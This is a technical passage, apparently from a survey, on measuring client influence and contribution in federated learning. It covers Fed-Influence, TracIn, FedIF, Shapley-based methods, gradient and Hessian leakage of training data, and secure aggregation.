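
| Method | Server computation | Computation per client | Upload per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients multiply out their Hessians | K²p² | m(np² + p³) | p² |
| Clients send the Hessian from each local step | K²mp² | mnp² | mp² |
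| Fed-Influence | K²mNₛp | 0 | mNₛp |

The overhead of Fed-Influence is linear in the number of parameters, but the factor mNₛ is large. In both experiments with convolutional networks, m, the number of local steps, was 2 and Nₛ was 50, so each participant uploaded 100 model-sized gradients per round, while ordinary training uploads one vector of that size. The logistic regression experiment used five local steps, so each participant uploaded 250 gradients per round.

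| Model | Ordinary upload per round | Fed-Influence gradients, m = 2 and Nₛ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters | 4 MB | 400 MB |
| Adapter, 4.2 million | 17 MB | 1.7 GB |
| 7 billion parameters | 28 GB | 2.8 TB |

For a model with a million parameters, a client that takes part in six rounds sends 2.4 GB of gradients. That is more than the 2.1 GB needed for 265 rounds of distributed conjugate gradient, although those 265 rounds cover only one query. Phones on mobile connections would struggle to upload that much data.

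The zero for client computation also depends on the software. Training programs normally compute one gradient for a whole batch, and getting a gradient for each record can take a separate backward pass. Wang, Song and colleagues avoid this by storing each layer's inputs and output gradients, whose outer product is the record's gradient for that layer. A federation could upload these two vectors instead of the gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, and one input per record, the vectors take 33 KB and the gradient takes 67 MB. The saving is smaller for text and images, where a layer processes many positions per record. The inputs may also expose the record more directly than its gradient does.

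In a small federation, the server could instead send d to the clients. Each client would update it at every local step using exact Hessian-vector products, then return the result. With five hospitals, each would receive and return four vectors per round, one for each of the other hospitals, instead of uploading 100 gradients. Each vector would add about as much computation per local step as one gradient. With 100 clients, each would have to receive and return 99 vectors, so this method would not reduce communication.

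### Agreement with retraining

Xue and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of retraining the model without each client in turn. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss after the last round. FEMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters.

| Model and data | Clients | Rounds | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, synthetic non-IID data | 1,000, of which 200 scored | 1,000 | 0.986 |
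| Convolutional network without activation functions, FEMNIST, IID | 50 | 500 | 0.796 |
| Convolutional network, FEMNIST, non-IID | 100 | 2,000 | 0.620 |

For logistic regression, the estimates could nearly replace retraining. For the network, a correlation of 0.620 means that a straight-line fit to the estimates explains about 38% of the variation in the true effects. This may be enough to pick out clients worth investigating, but it is a weak basis for deciding how much to pay each one. The network was too large to test with exact Hessians, so the result does not separate the error of the sampled gradients from the error of the recursion itself.

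### From removal to credit: TracIn

Most of the traffic in Fed-Influence comes from computing the carried-over term. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which avoids that term. TracIn instead adds up how much the query's loss fell in each training step that used a given record.

A step from θₜ₋₁ to θₜ changes the query's loss by about ∇L(query)ᵀ(θₜ − θₜ₋₁). If the step used one record, then θₜ − θₜ₋₁ = −η∇L(record), and the loss falls by about

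η ∇L(query)ᵀ∇L(record).

TracIn sums these products over training, computing both gradients at each step's current parameters. For a batch of b records, it divides each record's product by b. A positive total means the record helped, which is the opposite of the sign convention for influence scores.

The approximation is good for small steps. Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual changes in loss for single steps on a network of 240,000 parameters trained on handwritten digits. They had lowered the learning rate and enlarged the batches for this experiment, which makes the approximation more accurate.

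Sundararajan and Krichene (2022), in *Reciprocity in Machine Learning*, describe TracIn as measuring a record's effect on the model during training, while leave-one-out retraining measures how the model would differ without that record. If two records are identical, deleting either one may change almost nothing, so leave-one-out scores both near zero even when the pair matters, whereas TracIn credits both. Sundararajan and Krichene also found leave-one-out scores noisier, since deleting one person's data from a large dataset barely changes the model.

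But TracIn totals can keep growing after the model has stopped changing. In the two-client example with one local step, training settles at θ = 8. In every later round, client 1 pulls the average down by 0.4 and client 2 pulls it up by 0.4. For a query with loss ½(θ − 10)², whose gradient there is −2, client 1 loses 0.8 of credit per round and client 2 gains 0.8. After 100 more rounds, their totals have each moved by 80 in opposite directions, although the model is the same and removing client 1 would still reduce the query's loss by only 2. The Fed-Influence recursion avoids this because it shrinks older effects by multiplying them by 0.6 in each round.

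### FedIF

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight and Robust Federated Data Valuation*, apply TracIn to clients. Their method, FedIF, starts by treating client i's local training as one gradient step. Then η∇Lᵢ(θₜ₋₁) = θₜ₋₁ − θₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, and the client's TracIn credit for the round is

(θₜ₋₁ − θₜ⁽ⁱ⁾)ᵀ ∇L(validation set).

The server already has both models and can compute the validation gradient itself, so the clients send nothing extra. One validation gradient per round is enough for all participating clients. The formula also works for clients that do not use plain gradient descent, because it uses the update itself. In central training, *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) likewise replaces a record's gradient with the direction in which the optimiser moved.

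FedIF then turns the credits into weights for averaging the clients' models.

1. The server divides each update by its length before taking the dot product.
2. It rescales the round's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. It blends each participant's new score with its running score, giving the new one a weight of 0.3 or 0.4. Absent clients keep their old scores.
4. It weights each client's model by its running score.

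The last formula, as printed, divides by the scores of all clients, including those absent from the round, so the participants' weights would usually add up to less than one. The code presumably divides by only the participants' scores.

These steps help with noise but change what the score means. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of a million parameters makes an update about 100 units longer, which can produce a large dot product by chance. Dividing by the length removes this effect, and Tang and colleagues found that it considerably improved accuracy when clients added noise. But it also gives a large useful update the same score as a tiny one in the same direction. The rescaling assigns 0 to the lowest-scoring participant in every round, even if every participant helped.

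In the experiments, 100 clients trained image classifiers for 100 rounds, with 10 participating in each round. The table shows test accuracy for ordinary federated averaging, FedIF and AFedSV, which estimates Shapley values by sampling.

| Dataset and fault | Federated averaging | AFedSV | FedIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no faults | 62.5% | 63.1% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10, half the clients have 50–60% wrong labels | 54.0% | 56.1% | 59.1% |
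| CIFAR-10, 60% of clients add strong noise to updates | 36.7% | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 70% of clients train on 70–80% adversarial images | 56.0% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 60% of clients have 60–70% wrong labels | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.9% |

FedIF did well against noise and wrong labels, but it did worse than ordinary averaging on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool the model. Tang and colleagues explain that such images can produce updates that point in nearly the same direction as honest ones, and FedIF measures only direction. The experiments compare only model accuracy. They do not compare FedIF's scores with the effect of removing clients, so there are no correlations like those reported for Fed-Influence.

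FedIF's claimed saving of up to 450 times is for the server's aggregation step, compared with AFedSV alone. On CIFAR-10, that step took 0.18 seconds per round with FedIF and 92 seconds with AFedSV, a ratio of 500. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio was 446. AFedSV takes longer because it tests many combinations of client models on the validation set.

FedIF keeps its overhead low by accepting several limitations. It scores whole clients rather than individual records. Clients could score their own records if the server sent them the validation gradient, which would add one download per round. FedIF also ignores the curvature of the training loss and the effect of earlier rounds on later ones. Its first-order formula assumes a small step, but clients in the experiments averaged about 160 local steps per round.

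Finally, every score above depends on a public validation set. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye et al., 2026) points out that such a set may not exist, and instead scores a client by how evenly the update to its model's last layer spreads across classes. In the paper's experiments, the score correlated strongly with the accuracy each client's model reached by itself. That accuracy measures data quality, which can differ from influence when several clients hold similar data.

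### Shapley values along the training path

The dot product in TracIn is a Shapley value if each round's change in loss is linear in the updates. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) proves this for records in a batch. In a linear approximation, a record contributes the same amount whichever other records are present, so averaging its contribution over subsets gives that same amount. FedIF's dot product, before the rescaling, is therefore a Shapley score that ignores interactions between clients.

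Interactions between clients matter when their updates duplicate one another. Suppose the model has two parameters, x and y, both equal to 0, and the query's loss is ½(x − 1)² + ½(y − 1)². Clients A and B each add 0.5 to x, and client C adds 0.5 to y.

| Client | Dot product | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The dot products give all three clients the same credit. The Shapley value gives C more, because the second step along x helps less than the first. The dot products add up to 1.5, but the loss falls by only 0.875, which is the sum of the Shapley values.

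A second-order approximation includes these interactions. If uᵢ is client i's weighted update, U the sum of all the updates and H the Hessian of the query's loss, the Shapley value is

−∇L(query)ᵀuᵢ − ½uᵢᵀHU,

which gives the exact values in the table. This Hessian involves only the server's test examples, and a single product HU covers all the clients in a round. In tests on GPT-2, Wang, Mittal and colleagues found errors below 10% for the first-order approximation of a training step and below 4% for the second-order one. A federated round contains many steps, so both errors would probably be larger.

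Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarding the Heroes* that linear scores give redundant clients too much credit, and they measure the interactions between clients directly. The server compresses each update to about 1,000 numbers, groups similar clients and estimates a Shapley value for each group by evaluating combinations of groups on a trusted validation set. On a dataset of chest X-rays, this took under 15 seconds, compared with more than five hours for a standard sampling method. The client rankings had correlations above 0.93 with exact Shapley values.

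Within each group, however, the method splits the reward among clients by applying an exponential function to each client's dot product with the validation gradient. In the paper's example, a well-aligned client receives 148 times the reward of an average one. This may help the server find valuable clients, but it makes payments very sensitive to small differences between similar clients.

The Trajectory Shapley Value takes a different measure of success. Kuznetsov and Wang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, have the server train briefly on its own validation data in each round, starting from the current model. The resulting update, Δ_val, serves as a reference. A set of clients whose updates average Δ has the value

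1 / (1 + ‖Δ − Δ_val‖² / ‖Δ_val‖²),

which is 1 for a perfect match and ½ for no update at all. The server estimates each participant's Shapley value from 20 random orderings, adds the values over rounds, and uses the totals as averaging weights, with negative totals set to zero.

This measure penalises distance from the reference in any direction. If the reference update is 1, a client that sends 3 is as far away as one that sends −1, and each alone has a value of 0.2. A client can therefore lose credit for moving the model too far in a useful direction.

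Kuznetsov and Wang tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, of which 20 or 50 trained on systematically wrong labels. It reached higher final accuracy than both federated averaging and weighting clients by the effect of leaving out each one's update. When 20 clients were faulty, it gave zero weight to all of them, but also to many honest clients with non-IID data. The leave-one-out method gave most of those honest clients appreciable weight. Kuznetsov and Wang suggest that the excluded honest clients contributed little of use. Another possible reason is that the reference came from only 500 validation images, and a client with just one or two classes will rarely produce an update similar to it.

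The Trajectory Shapley Value scores each round separately and adds up the results, as TracIn does. Despite its name, it does not estimate how an effect carries through later rounds. Like FedIF, it also changes the training it measures, because the scores set the clients' weights. Once a client's weight is zero, removing that client has no further direct effect on the model. *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) cites evidence that contribution estimates vary considerably with how the server combines updates, so a payment scheme would need to fix the method of combining them in advance.

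Fed-Influence, FedIF and these Shapley methods all require the server to see each client's individual update. Secure aggregation hides these updates, and *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that it leaves only a few combinations of clients for the server to evaluate. Fed-Influence exposes the most information because clients also upload gradients of individual records, from which the server may be able to reconstruct the records.

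## What gradients and Hessian-vector products reveal about the data

In ordinary federated training, a client's update mixes the gradients of many records over several local steps, and the model changes between updates. Influence calculations remove much of this mixing. Fed-Influence has clients upload the gradients of single records. Distributed conjugate gradient holds the model fixed while the server sends a series of vectors, so all of a client's replies are computed from the same data at the same parameters. Because the server chooses the vectors, a curious operator could pick ones that help it learn about the records.

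### Recovering a record from its gradient

Take a linear unit that predicts w·x + b from an input x, with loss ½e², where e is the prediction minus the correct value. The gradient is e·x with respect to the weights w and e with respect to the bias b, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x.

For the input (3, 5) and an error of −0.4, the client sends the weight gradient (−1.2, −2.0) and the bias gradient −0.4. The server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient and gets (3, 5). It also knows the model, so it can compute the prediction and subtract the error to find the correct value. Training the model well does not prevent this, because an error of −0.0004 would make all three numbers a thousand times smaller but leave their ratios the same.

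*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) sets out the same calculation for any fully connected layer with a bias. It recovers the inputs to that layer, which are the record itself only if the layer comes first in the network. In a standard classifier, the gradient also reveals the label, because the bias gradient at the output is negative only for the correct class.

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient does not recover the inputs when the client averages gradients over several records. Suppose the client adds a second record, with input (1, 1) and error 0.6. The weight gradients sum to (−0.6, −1.4) and the bias gradients to 0.2. Their ratio is (−3, −7), which resembles neither record. Fowl and colleagues describe an exception for logistic regression with many classes. Each class has its own row of weights, so a batch in which no two records share a label can still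 leak every record.

The query can leak in the same way. In the conjugate gradient protocol, the server first sends every client the query gradient. If the query concerns one patient and the model starts with a fully connected layer, every client can recover that patient's data by division.

### Recovering a record from its curvature

With squared loss, no bias and a single record x, the Hessian is xxᵀ, so

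Hv = x(x·v),

which is a multiple of the record. For x = (3, 5) and v = (1, 0), the client returns (9, 15). The server can find the multiple up to its sign, because v·Hv = (x·v)² = 9. The record is therefore (3, 5) or (−3, −5). A bias settles the sign, since it acts as an extra input that always equals 1. The reply becomes (9, 15, 3), and dividing by the last entry gives (3, 5). The same division works for the first fully connected layer of a neural network. With squared loss on a linear model, the Hessian does not depend on the correct value, so that stays hidden.

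A client normally averages over all its records, so for a linear model its Hessian is the second-moment matrix, whose entries are the average products of each pair of inputs. For the records (3, 5) and (1, 1), this matrix has rows (5, 8) and (8, 13). Multiplying it by (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives its columns. For a model with d inputs, the products with d linearly independent vectors recover the whole matrix.

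The server's operator can work out each client's Hessian without breaking the protocol. The search directions in conjugate gradient are linearly independent, so for a model with d parameters, d steps give the server enough replies. One of the datasets that Elgabli and colleagues used has 40 features, so 40 rounds would be enough. For a model with a million parameters, 265 rounds cover only 265 of the million directions. Clients that send K-FAC's factor A reveal the second-moment matrix of a layer's inputs in a single message.

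If the inputs are yes-or-no answers, multiplying this matrix by the number of records gives exact counts for every pair of answers. A count of one for a rare disease in a certain district reveals a fact about one patient. But the matrix does not usually identify whole records. The records (3, 5) and (1, 1) give the same matrix, apart from rounding, as (2.83, 4.24) and (1.41, 2.83), and as infinitely many other pairs. Background knowledge can remove this ambiguity. If all the inputs are known to be positive whole numbers, (3, 5) and (1, 1) are the only pair that fits.

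Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023), in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*, showed that an analyst who can choose vectors can recover private data from working software. They tested DataSHIELD, a system for biomedical research that lets analysts compute approved statistics on data they cannot see. In version 6.2.0, an analyst could supply a vector of known numbers, one per patient, and ask for its covariance with a private variable. Each answer gives one linear equation in the private values. From 250 such answers, the researchers recovered the body mass index of 250 synthetic patients with a maximum error of 2 × 10⁻¹². They also recovered the data in TensorFlow Federated, a framework for experiments with federated learning.

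Each request was harmless by itself, so DataSHIELD's minimum sample sizes did not stop the attack. Adding random noise to the answers did not stop it either, since the analyst could repeat the requests and average the noise away.

Hessian-vector products reveal less than these covariances. The vector v has one entry per parameter, so the server cannot use it to weight records individually. FedRain's messages have one entry per record, but its two companies encrypt them. Repeated queries are still a problem for any influence calculation at a fixed model. If clients add fresh noise to each reply, a server can send the same v a hundred times and average the replies to cut the noise to a tenth.

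### The cited evidence that Hessians leak

Papers on second-order federated training often warn that Hessians expose data, but the source they cite does not show this. Elgabli and colleagues write that a Hessian's eigenvalues can reveal important information about input images, citing *Accurate Image Analysis of the Retina Using Hessian Matrix and Binarisation* (Yin, Ng and colleagues, 2014). *Federated Cubic Regularized Newton Learning with Sparsification-amplified Differential Privacy* (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites the same paper and extends the warning to compressed Hessians, such as those in FedNL, when compression leaves the eigenvalues nearly intact.

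Yin and colleagues developed a method for tracing blood vessels in photographs of the retina. They compute their Hessian from a photograph they already have, taking the second derivatives of its brightness with respect to position. This Hessian involves no training loss, so it provides no evidence about whether a model's Hessian leaks training data.

Elgabli and colleagues also give a sounder argument. In linear regression the Hessian is DᵀD, where D is the table of inputs. DᵀD is the second-moment matrix multiplied by the number of records, so it reveals the same totals, and the warning is justified for linear models. The evidence is weaker for deep networks. The algebra shows that a single record can leak through the first fully connected layer, but neither paper tests an attack that recovers records from a client's averaged Hessian.

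In FedNew, clients send only the solution of a local equation. Elgabli and colleagues prove that an eavesdropper cannot uniquely derive either the gradient or the Hessian, because the eavesdropper has one equation with three unknowns. But a record can leak even if both stay hidden. Suppose a client has the single record (3, 5) and a linear model with a bias, and FedNew's running correction and shared average both start at zero. The client's first message is then a multiple of (3, 5, 1), and dividing by the last entry gives the record. Clients with many records are safer because their messages mix those records, but the proof does not consider this mixing.

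### Reconstructing images

Most image models begin with convolutions, so simple division does not recover the image. An attacker can instead use gradient inversion, which starts from a random image, computes its gradient, and adjusts the image until its gradient matches the one the client sent.

In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) argue in detail that such attacks mostly fail on modern image models. They assumed an honest-but-curious server, gave the attacker every label, and used a single local step. Most of their tests used a single image.

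| Model | Conditions | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | One ImageNet image | Coarse structure and colours |
| Swin-T | Two ImageNet images | Almost only noise |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T | One ImageNet image | Weak traces of colour |
| MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 | One ImageNet image | Almost only noise |
| ResNet-18, normalisation before convolution | 16 small images, training mode | Recognisable content |
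| ResNet-18, normalisation after convolution | 16 small images, training mode | No recognisable content |
| ResNet-18, normalisation after convolution | Inference mode | Recognisable content |
| YOLOv8-nano, an object detector | One image, training mode | Noise or weak colour |
| YOLOv8-nano | One image, inference mode | Faint but visible structure |
| RetinaNet and DETR, object detectors | One image, either mode | Noise or weak colour |

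Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network differently in training and inference modes. In training mode it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so the gradient depends on the unknown image in a complicated way. In inference mode it uses fixed averages, which makes the gradient easier to invert.

Inference mode is the natural choice for computing influence scores, because in training mode a record's loss would depend on the other records in its batch. A per-record influence gradient also covers only one image and involves no local steps. The conditions that make attacks easier are therefore normal for per-record influence gradients, although Valadi and colleagues consider inference-mode updates unrealistic because clients do not normally train that way.

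Even so, the gradient of a single record does not always reveal an image. From four of the five ImageNet models, the researchers recovered at most traces of colour from one image, although they had looked for vulnerable targets. But they tested only one target per setting and excluded attacks that use a learned model of what images look like. They cite GradViT, an earlier attack of this kind, which reconstructed full-size images from the gradients of vision transformers. They also warn that many medical imaging systems use small networks and low-resolution images, which resemble the vulnerable cases.

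Larger batches generally make reconstruction harder but do not prevent it. Fowl and colleagues report that the best attack at the time recovered 28% of the images in a batch of 48 from a ResNet-50 model, by a generous measure of recovery.

Data is also harder to reconstruct when a client takes several local steps, because the server sees neither the intermediate models nor the order of the batches. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) partly overcomes this by using the fact that a client trains on the same images in every pass over its data, and it presents such reconstruction as a realistic threat. Fowl and colleagues argue that mixing gradients over several steps is not fundamentally safer than mixing them over several records. An influence calculation at the final model lacks even the limited protection that local steps provide.

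### Reconstructing text

A guess about training text is easier to confirm than a guess about an image. An attacker can compute the gradient of a candidate sentence and compare it with the observed gradient, and the two match almost exactly if the sentence is correct.

Until recently, the number of tokens (words or parts of words) behind a gradient limited these attacks. DAGER, a leading method, tests which tokens are consistent with the gradients of the model's first layer. The test stops working when the number of tokens approaches the model's hidden dimension, the length of the vectors it uses internally. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) got past this limit by subtracting the gradients of sentences already recovered, which made the remaining sentences easier to find. The attack recovered up to 80.2% of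 the sentences exactly, with no false matches, from gradients covering up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension.

The attacker in that work was an ordinary client that saw only the average of the other clients' gradients. Secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, would therefore not be enough to stop the attack. The attack assumes that clients train all the model's parameters and that each sends a single raw gradient rather than an update from several local steps. The researchers also designed it for one family of language models, in which each layer's attention and feed-forward parts run in parallel.

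Older methods can easily invert the influence gradient of a single text record. A record of 300 tokens is far below the token limit for a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096. The more complex image models mostly resisted inversion better, but a larger hidden dimension in a language model lets DAGER handle more tokens per gradient.

Training only an adapter reduces what clients send, and *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) notes that this leaves an attacker with less information, but it may still be enough to reconstruct the training text. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) recovered text from batches of up to 128 examples, with scores above 99 out of 100 for overlap with the original words and word pairs. They tested three language models, including one with 7 billion parameters, and assumed an honest-but-curious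 server.

That attack relies on an adapter placed directly after the model's embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. Chen and colleagues say it would not directly apply to other ways of training a small set of parameters, so it does not show how much the low-rank adapters in the earlier cost estimates leak. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) recovered both text and images from low-rank adapters with high fidelity, but it assumes a malicious server that sends clients a poisoned pretrained model.

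A malicious server can also change the model to recover individual images despite averaging. Fowl and colleagues calculate that a server that added a layer with 156 specially chosen units could expect to recover more than half of a batch of 64 images perfectly. Valadi and colleagues point out that clients can detect such changes. A misused influence query would probably be harder to detect, because a legitimate search direction also looks like an arbitrary list of numbers.

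### How likely reconstruction is in practice

Valadi and colleagues argue that gradient inversion is improbable in modern image systems because the gradients do not contain enough usable information. Many different images produce nearly the same gradient, so a better search method would not identify the right one. In their view, attacks have improved mainly through easier assumptions, such as simpler models or an attacker with more background knowledge. Real deployments also tend to use larger batches and more local steps than the tests of these attacks did.

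Exaggerating the risk also has drawbacks. In a Swedish pilot project, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the providers did not extend the project. Valadi and colleagues cite this as a case where a clearer view of the risk matters, but they acknowledge that the project used tabular patient data, which their image experiments do not cover.

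The opposing case is that attacks in 2026 recovered exact sentences from language models under conditions that earlier methods could not handle, and that a failed reconstruction shows only that one attack failed. Valadi and colleagues accept that gradients may still reveal attributes of the data when the image cannot be reconstructed. For a hospital, leaking one patient's record is serious even if the other 9,999 stay private.

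Both positions are compatible with the evidence because they mostly concern different messages. An honest-but-curious server is unlikely to reconstruct images from a modern model's updates if each update combines many images and several local steps. Averaging Hessian-vector products over thousands of records probably offers similar protection for large models, though the experiments above did not test these products. Single-record gradients are much riskier, especially for text, tabular data and small image models.

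### Fed-Influence's privacy claim

Xue and colleagues state that Fed-Influence works "without revealing any client's local private data". This is true only in the narrow sense that the records themselves stay on the client. The client still sends out single-record gradients, and the paper's main text does not analyse what they reveal.

In logistic regression with a bias term, the server can recover a record's input exactly from its gradient. Each class's weight gradient is the input multiplied by that class's bias gradient, so dividing the first by the second gives the input. The server does not need to know the model's parameters at the local step where the gradient was computed, because the division does not use them.

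The convolutional networks' gradients still reveal a lot. The network that Xue and colleagues describe has two fully connected layers with biases after its convolutions, so the server can compute the exact inputs to the first of these layers, as well as the label, from a single record's gradient. Recovering the original image would take gradient inversion. Xue and colleagues did not test such an attack, but the conditions favour it because the network is small and each gradient comes from a single image of a handwritten character.

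The uploads also cover most of a client's data over time. In one experiment, the server picked 5 of 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, so a typical client took part in 50 rounds. It ran two local steps per round and uploaded 50 gradients per step, for a total of 5,000. If it held 1,000 records and drew a fresh sample at each step, it would have uploaded gradients for about 99.4% of its records.

A small federation can avoid exposing individual gradients if the server sends its running estimate d to the clients, as described earlier. Each client then returns a vector that combines many of its records.

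## Computing influence through secure aggregation or encryption

Most of the leaks described above start from one client's message. Secure aggregation would hide that message by revealing only the sum of the clients' messages, but some influence calculations need more than the sum. Multi-party computation, a broader family of cryptographic methods, can hide even the sum and reveal only the final score, but it usually takes far more computation and communication.

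### How the masks cancel

The earlier example of cancelling masks had two clients. With more clients, each pair needs its own mask. Suppose three clients want to add 5, 3 and 4 modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits. Clients 1 and 2 share the random mask 17, clients 1 and 3 share 40, and clients 2 and 3 share 8. Each client also adds its own private mask.

| Client | Value | Masks shared with other clients | Private mask | Message |
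|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +17 + 40 | 31 | 93 |
| 2 | 3 | −17 + 8 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | −40 − 8 | 25 | 81 |

The messages add up to 180, or 80 modulo 100. The shared masks cancel in this sum, and the private masks add up to 68. Once the server learns the private masks, it subtracts them and gets 12, the correct total. The server learns nothing about a client's value from a single message, because client 1, for example, would be equally likely to send 93 whatever its value was.

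Clients add private masks because connections are unreliable. If client 3 disconnects before sending its message, the other two messages still contain the 40 and the 8 that client 3 should have cancelled, so clients 1 and 2 help the server reconstruct those shared masks. The server subtracts them, along with the private masks of clients 1 and 2, to get 99 − 48 − 43 = 8, the correct total for the two clients. If client 3's message then arrived late, the server could remove the shared masks from it, and only the private mask would still hide the value. *LightSecAgg* (2021) gives this risk as the reason for adding a private mask. For each client, the others help the server recover either the shared masks or the private mask, but never both.

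For a model with a million parameters, each pair of clients agrees on a short random seed and expands it into a mask of a million values. The original protocol, SecAgg, takes five exchanges of messages: advertising keys, sharing keys, collecting the masked data, checking consistency and unmasking (*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, 2022). The number of pairs becomes a problem in large federations, since 1,000 clients form 499,500 pairs. In a later version, SecAgg+, each client shares masks with only a few others. According to *DisAgg* (2026), this cuts the server's communication and checking from the order of N² to N log N for N clients.

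Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add numbers while they stay encrypted, could serve the same purpose, but *Flamingo* (2023) describes it as very resource-intensive for long vectors. Paillier encryption, a common scheme, produces 512-byte ciphertexts with a 2,048-bit key. Encrypting each entry of a 4 MB vector separately would expand it to 512 MB, while masking would leave it at about 4 MB. Clients can reduce the encrypted size by packing several entries into one ciphertext.

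### Which calculations need only sums

Distributed conjugate gradient works with secure aggregation almost unchanged. Each client multiplies its Hessian-vector product by its number of records and masks the result, and the server divides the sum of these results by N, the total number of records. The table groups the earlier methods by the information the server needs.

| Calculation | What the server needs | Works with secure aggregation |
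|---|---|---|
| Solving Hs = g with Hessian-vector products | One sum per solver step | Yes |
| Pooled K-FAC factors and EK-FAC's corrections | Two sums per model | Yes |
| DataInf | One sum per query | Yes |
| Compressed Fisher matrix | One sum per model | Yes, if all clients use the same projection |
| FedFisher with Kronecker factors | Each client's factors | No |
| FedIF and round-by-round Shapley values | Each client's update | No |
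| Fed-Influence | Each client's update and gradients of single records | No |

The masks add little traffic, but every solver step requires a run of the protocol. If clients set up new masks each time, 265 steps take 1,325 exchanges, or five per step. *Flamingo* is one of several protocols designed for many rounds of aggregation.

A dropout can let the server recover one client's contribution. If a client disconnects while the solver is running, the server may restart the solver without it. Both attempts begin by sending the query gradient g, and the model has not changed in between, so subtracting the second sum from the first gives the missing client's own product with g. This is less of a risk in ordinary training, because the model and the clients' updates change from round to round. Clients could protect themselves by refusing to answer for the same vector twice, but then the solver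 could not restart from g.

The same subtraction is possible with the Newton step for a whole client, because that step leaves the client out of the solve. A server that has already run the full solve for the same query can compare the first replies from the two solves. The ordinary influence formula avoids this because a client's score is −sᵀ times its total gradient. The client can compute and report this number itself, though the server has to trust the report.

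### Estimating one client's update from group sums

Attribution has to isolate one client's contribution, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. Setting a minimum group size does not resolve this conflict, because the aggregates of two large groups that differ by one client still reveal that client's update. Security researchers face the same problem. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an attacker can submit any erroneous parameters when the server cannot inspect individual updates.

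*FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) tries to identify which clients used particular training data while preserving the clients' privacy. In its setting, a publisher licenses watermarked documents to some institutions and wants to know which clients in a federation trained on them without permission. The watermark is a statistical bias in word choice or a set of invented facts, and a model trained on the documents learns it. A test on the shared model can detect the watermark but cannot tell which clients used the documents.

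To estimate client i's update, the server draws M random groups that contain i and N other clients, and M random groups of N clients without i. It obtains the sum of the updates in each group through secure aggregation and computes

Δ̂ᵢ = average sum of the groups with i − average sum of the groups without i.

Written out, this is

Δ̂ᵢ = Δᵢ + Σⱼ αⱼΔⱼ,

where αⱼ is the share of the groups with i that also contain client j, minus the share of the groups without i that contain j. Each αⱼ is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased. The other clients' updates act as noise, and the covariance of that noise is at most

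(1/p) · (2/M) · N(K − 1 − N)/(K − 2) · Σ₋ᵢ,

where K is the number of clients and Σ₋ᵢ is the covariance of the other clients' updates. The server rejects draws in which the other clients would cancel too completely, and p is the probability that a draw passes.

At the default settings of K = 10, N = 5 and M = 5, the two middle factors multiply to 1, and p is about 0.87. A single estimate can therefore differ from the true update by about as much as the clients' updates differ from one another.

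The publisher, which holds the watermark key, then scores each estimated update. It adds the update to the current model, runs the watermark test, and subtracts the current model's own score. The subtraction is needed because the shared model has already absorbed the watermark from earlier rounds. Without it, the test wrongly flagged at least 57% of the clean clients, even when the publisher had their exact updates. The publisher then adds up each client's scores over T rounds and divides by √T, so a steady signal grows with √T while the noise stays the same size. A result above 4 counts as a detection.

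In the main experiments, ten clients fine-tuned an adapter on a language model with 3 billion parameters for five rounds, and three of them had watermarked text in their training data. FedAttr found all three and flagged no others, with both types of watermark, two ways of combining adapters and three random seeds. Each pairing of watermark type and combining method covers only nine watermarked and 21 clean clients across the three seeds, so the true error rates could be a few percent or more. With M = 2 instead of 5, the method flagged 29% of clean clients. On very uneven data, it found only 67% of the watermarked clients after five rounds, but all of them after ten.

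Zhang and colleagues report that 500 group sums took 5 minutes and the watermark tests took 27 minutes, which together added 6.3% to the 8.5 hours of training. The overhead might be higher with real clients. With the pairwise masks described above, a client would have to upload a newly masked copy of its update for every group it belongs to, about 55 per round. For the 24.1 million adapter parameters in the experiment, these uploads would total 5.3 GB per client per round. The reported 0.6 seconds per sum leaves little time for such uploads over an ordinary connection.

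FedAttr detects watermarked text and does not compute influence functions. But FedIF's dot product is linear in the update before FedIF divides it by the update's length, so FedAttr's estimator would give an unbiased estimate of the undivided dot product. That estimate would have the same noise and privacy problems as FedAttr.

### How much protection remains

Zhang and colleagues bound the mutual information between a client's update and its estimate, which measures how much the estimate reveals about the update. In one round it is at most

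(d*/2) · log(1 + 1/(aN)) + C · d*/(aN), with a = (1 − N/(K − 1))/M.

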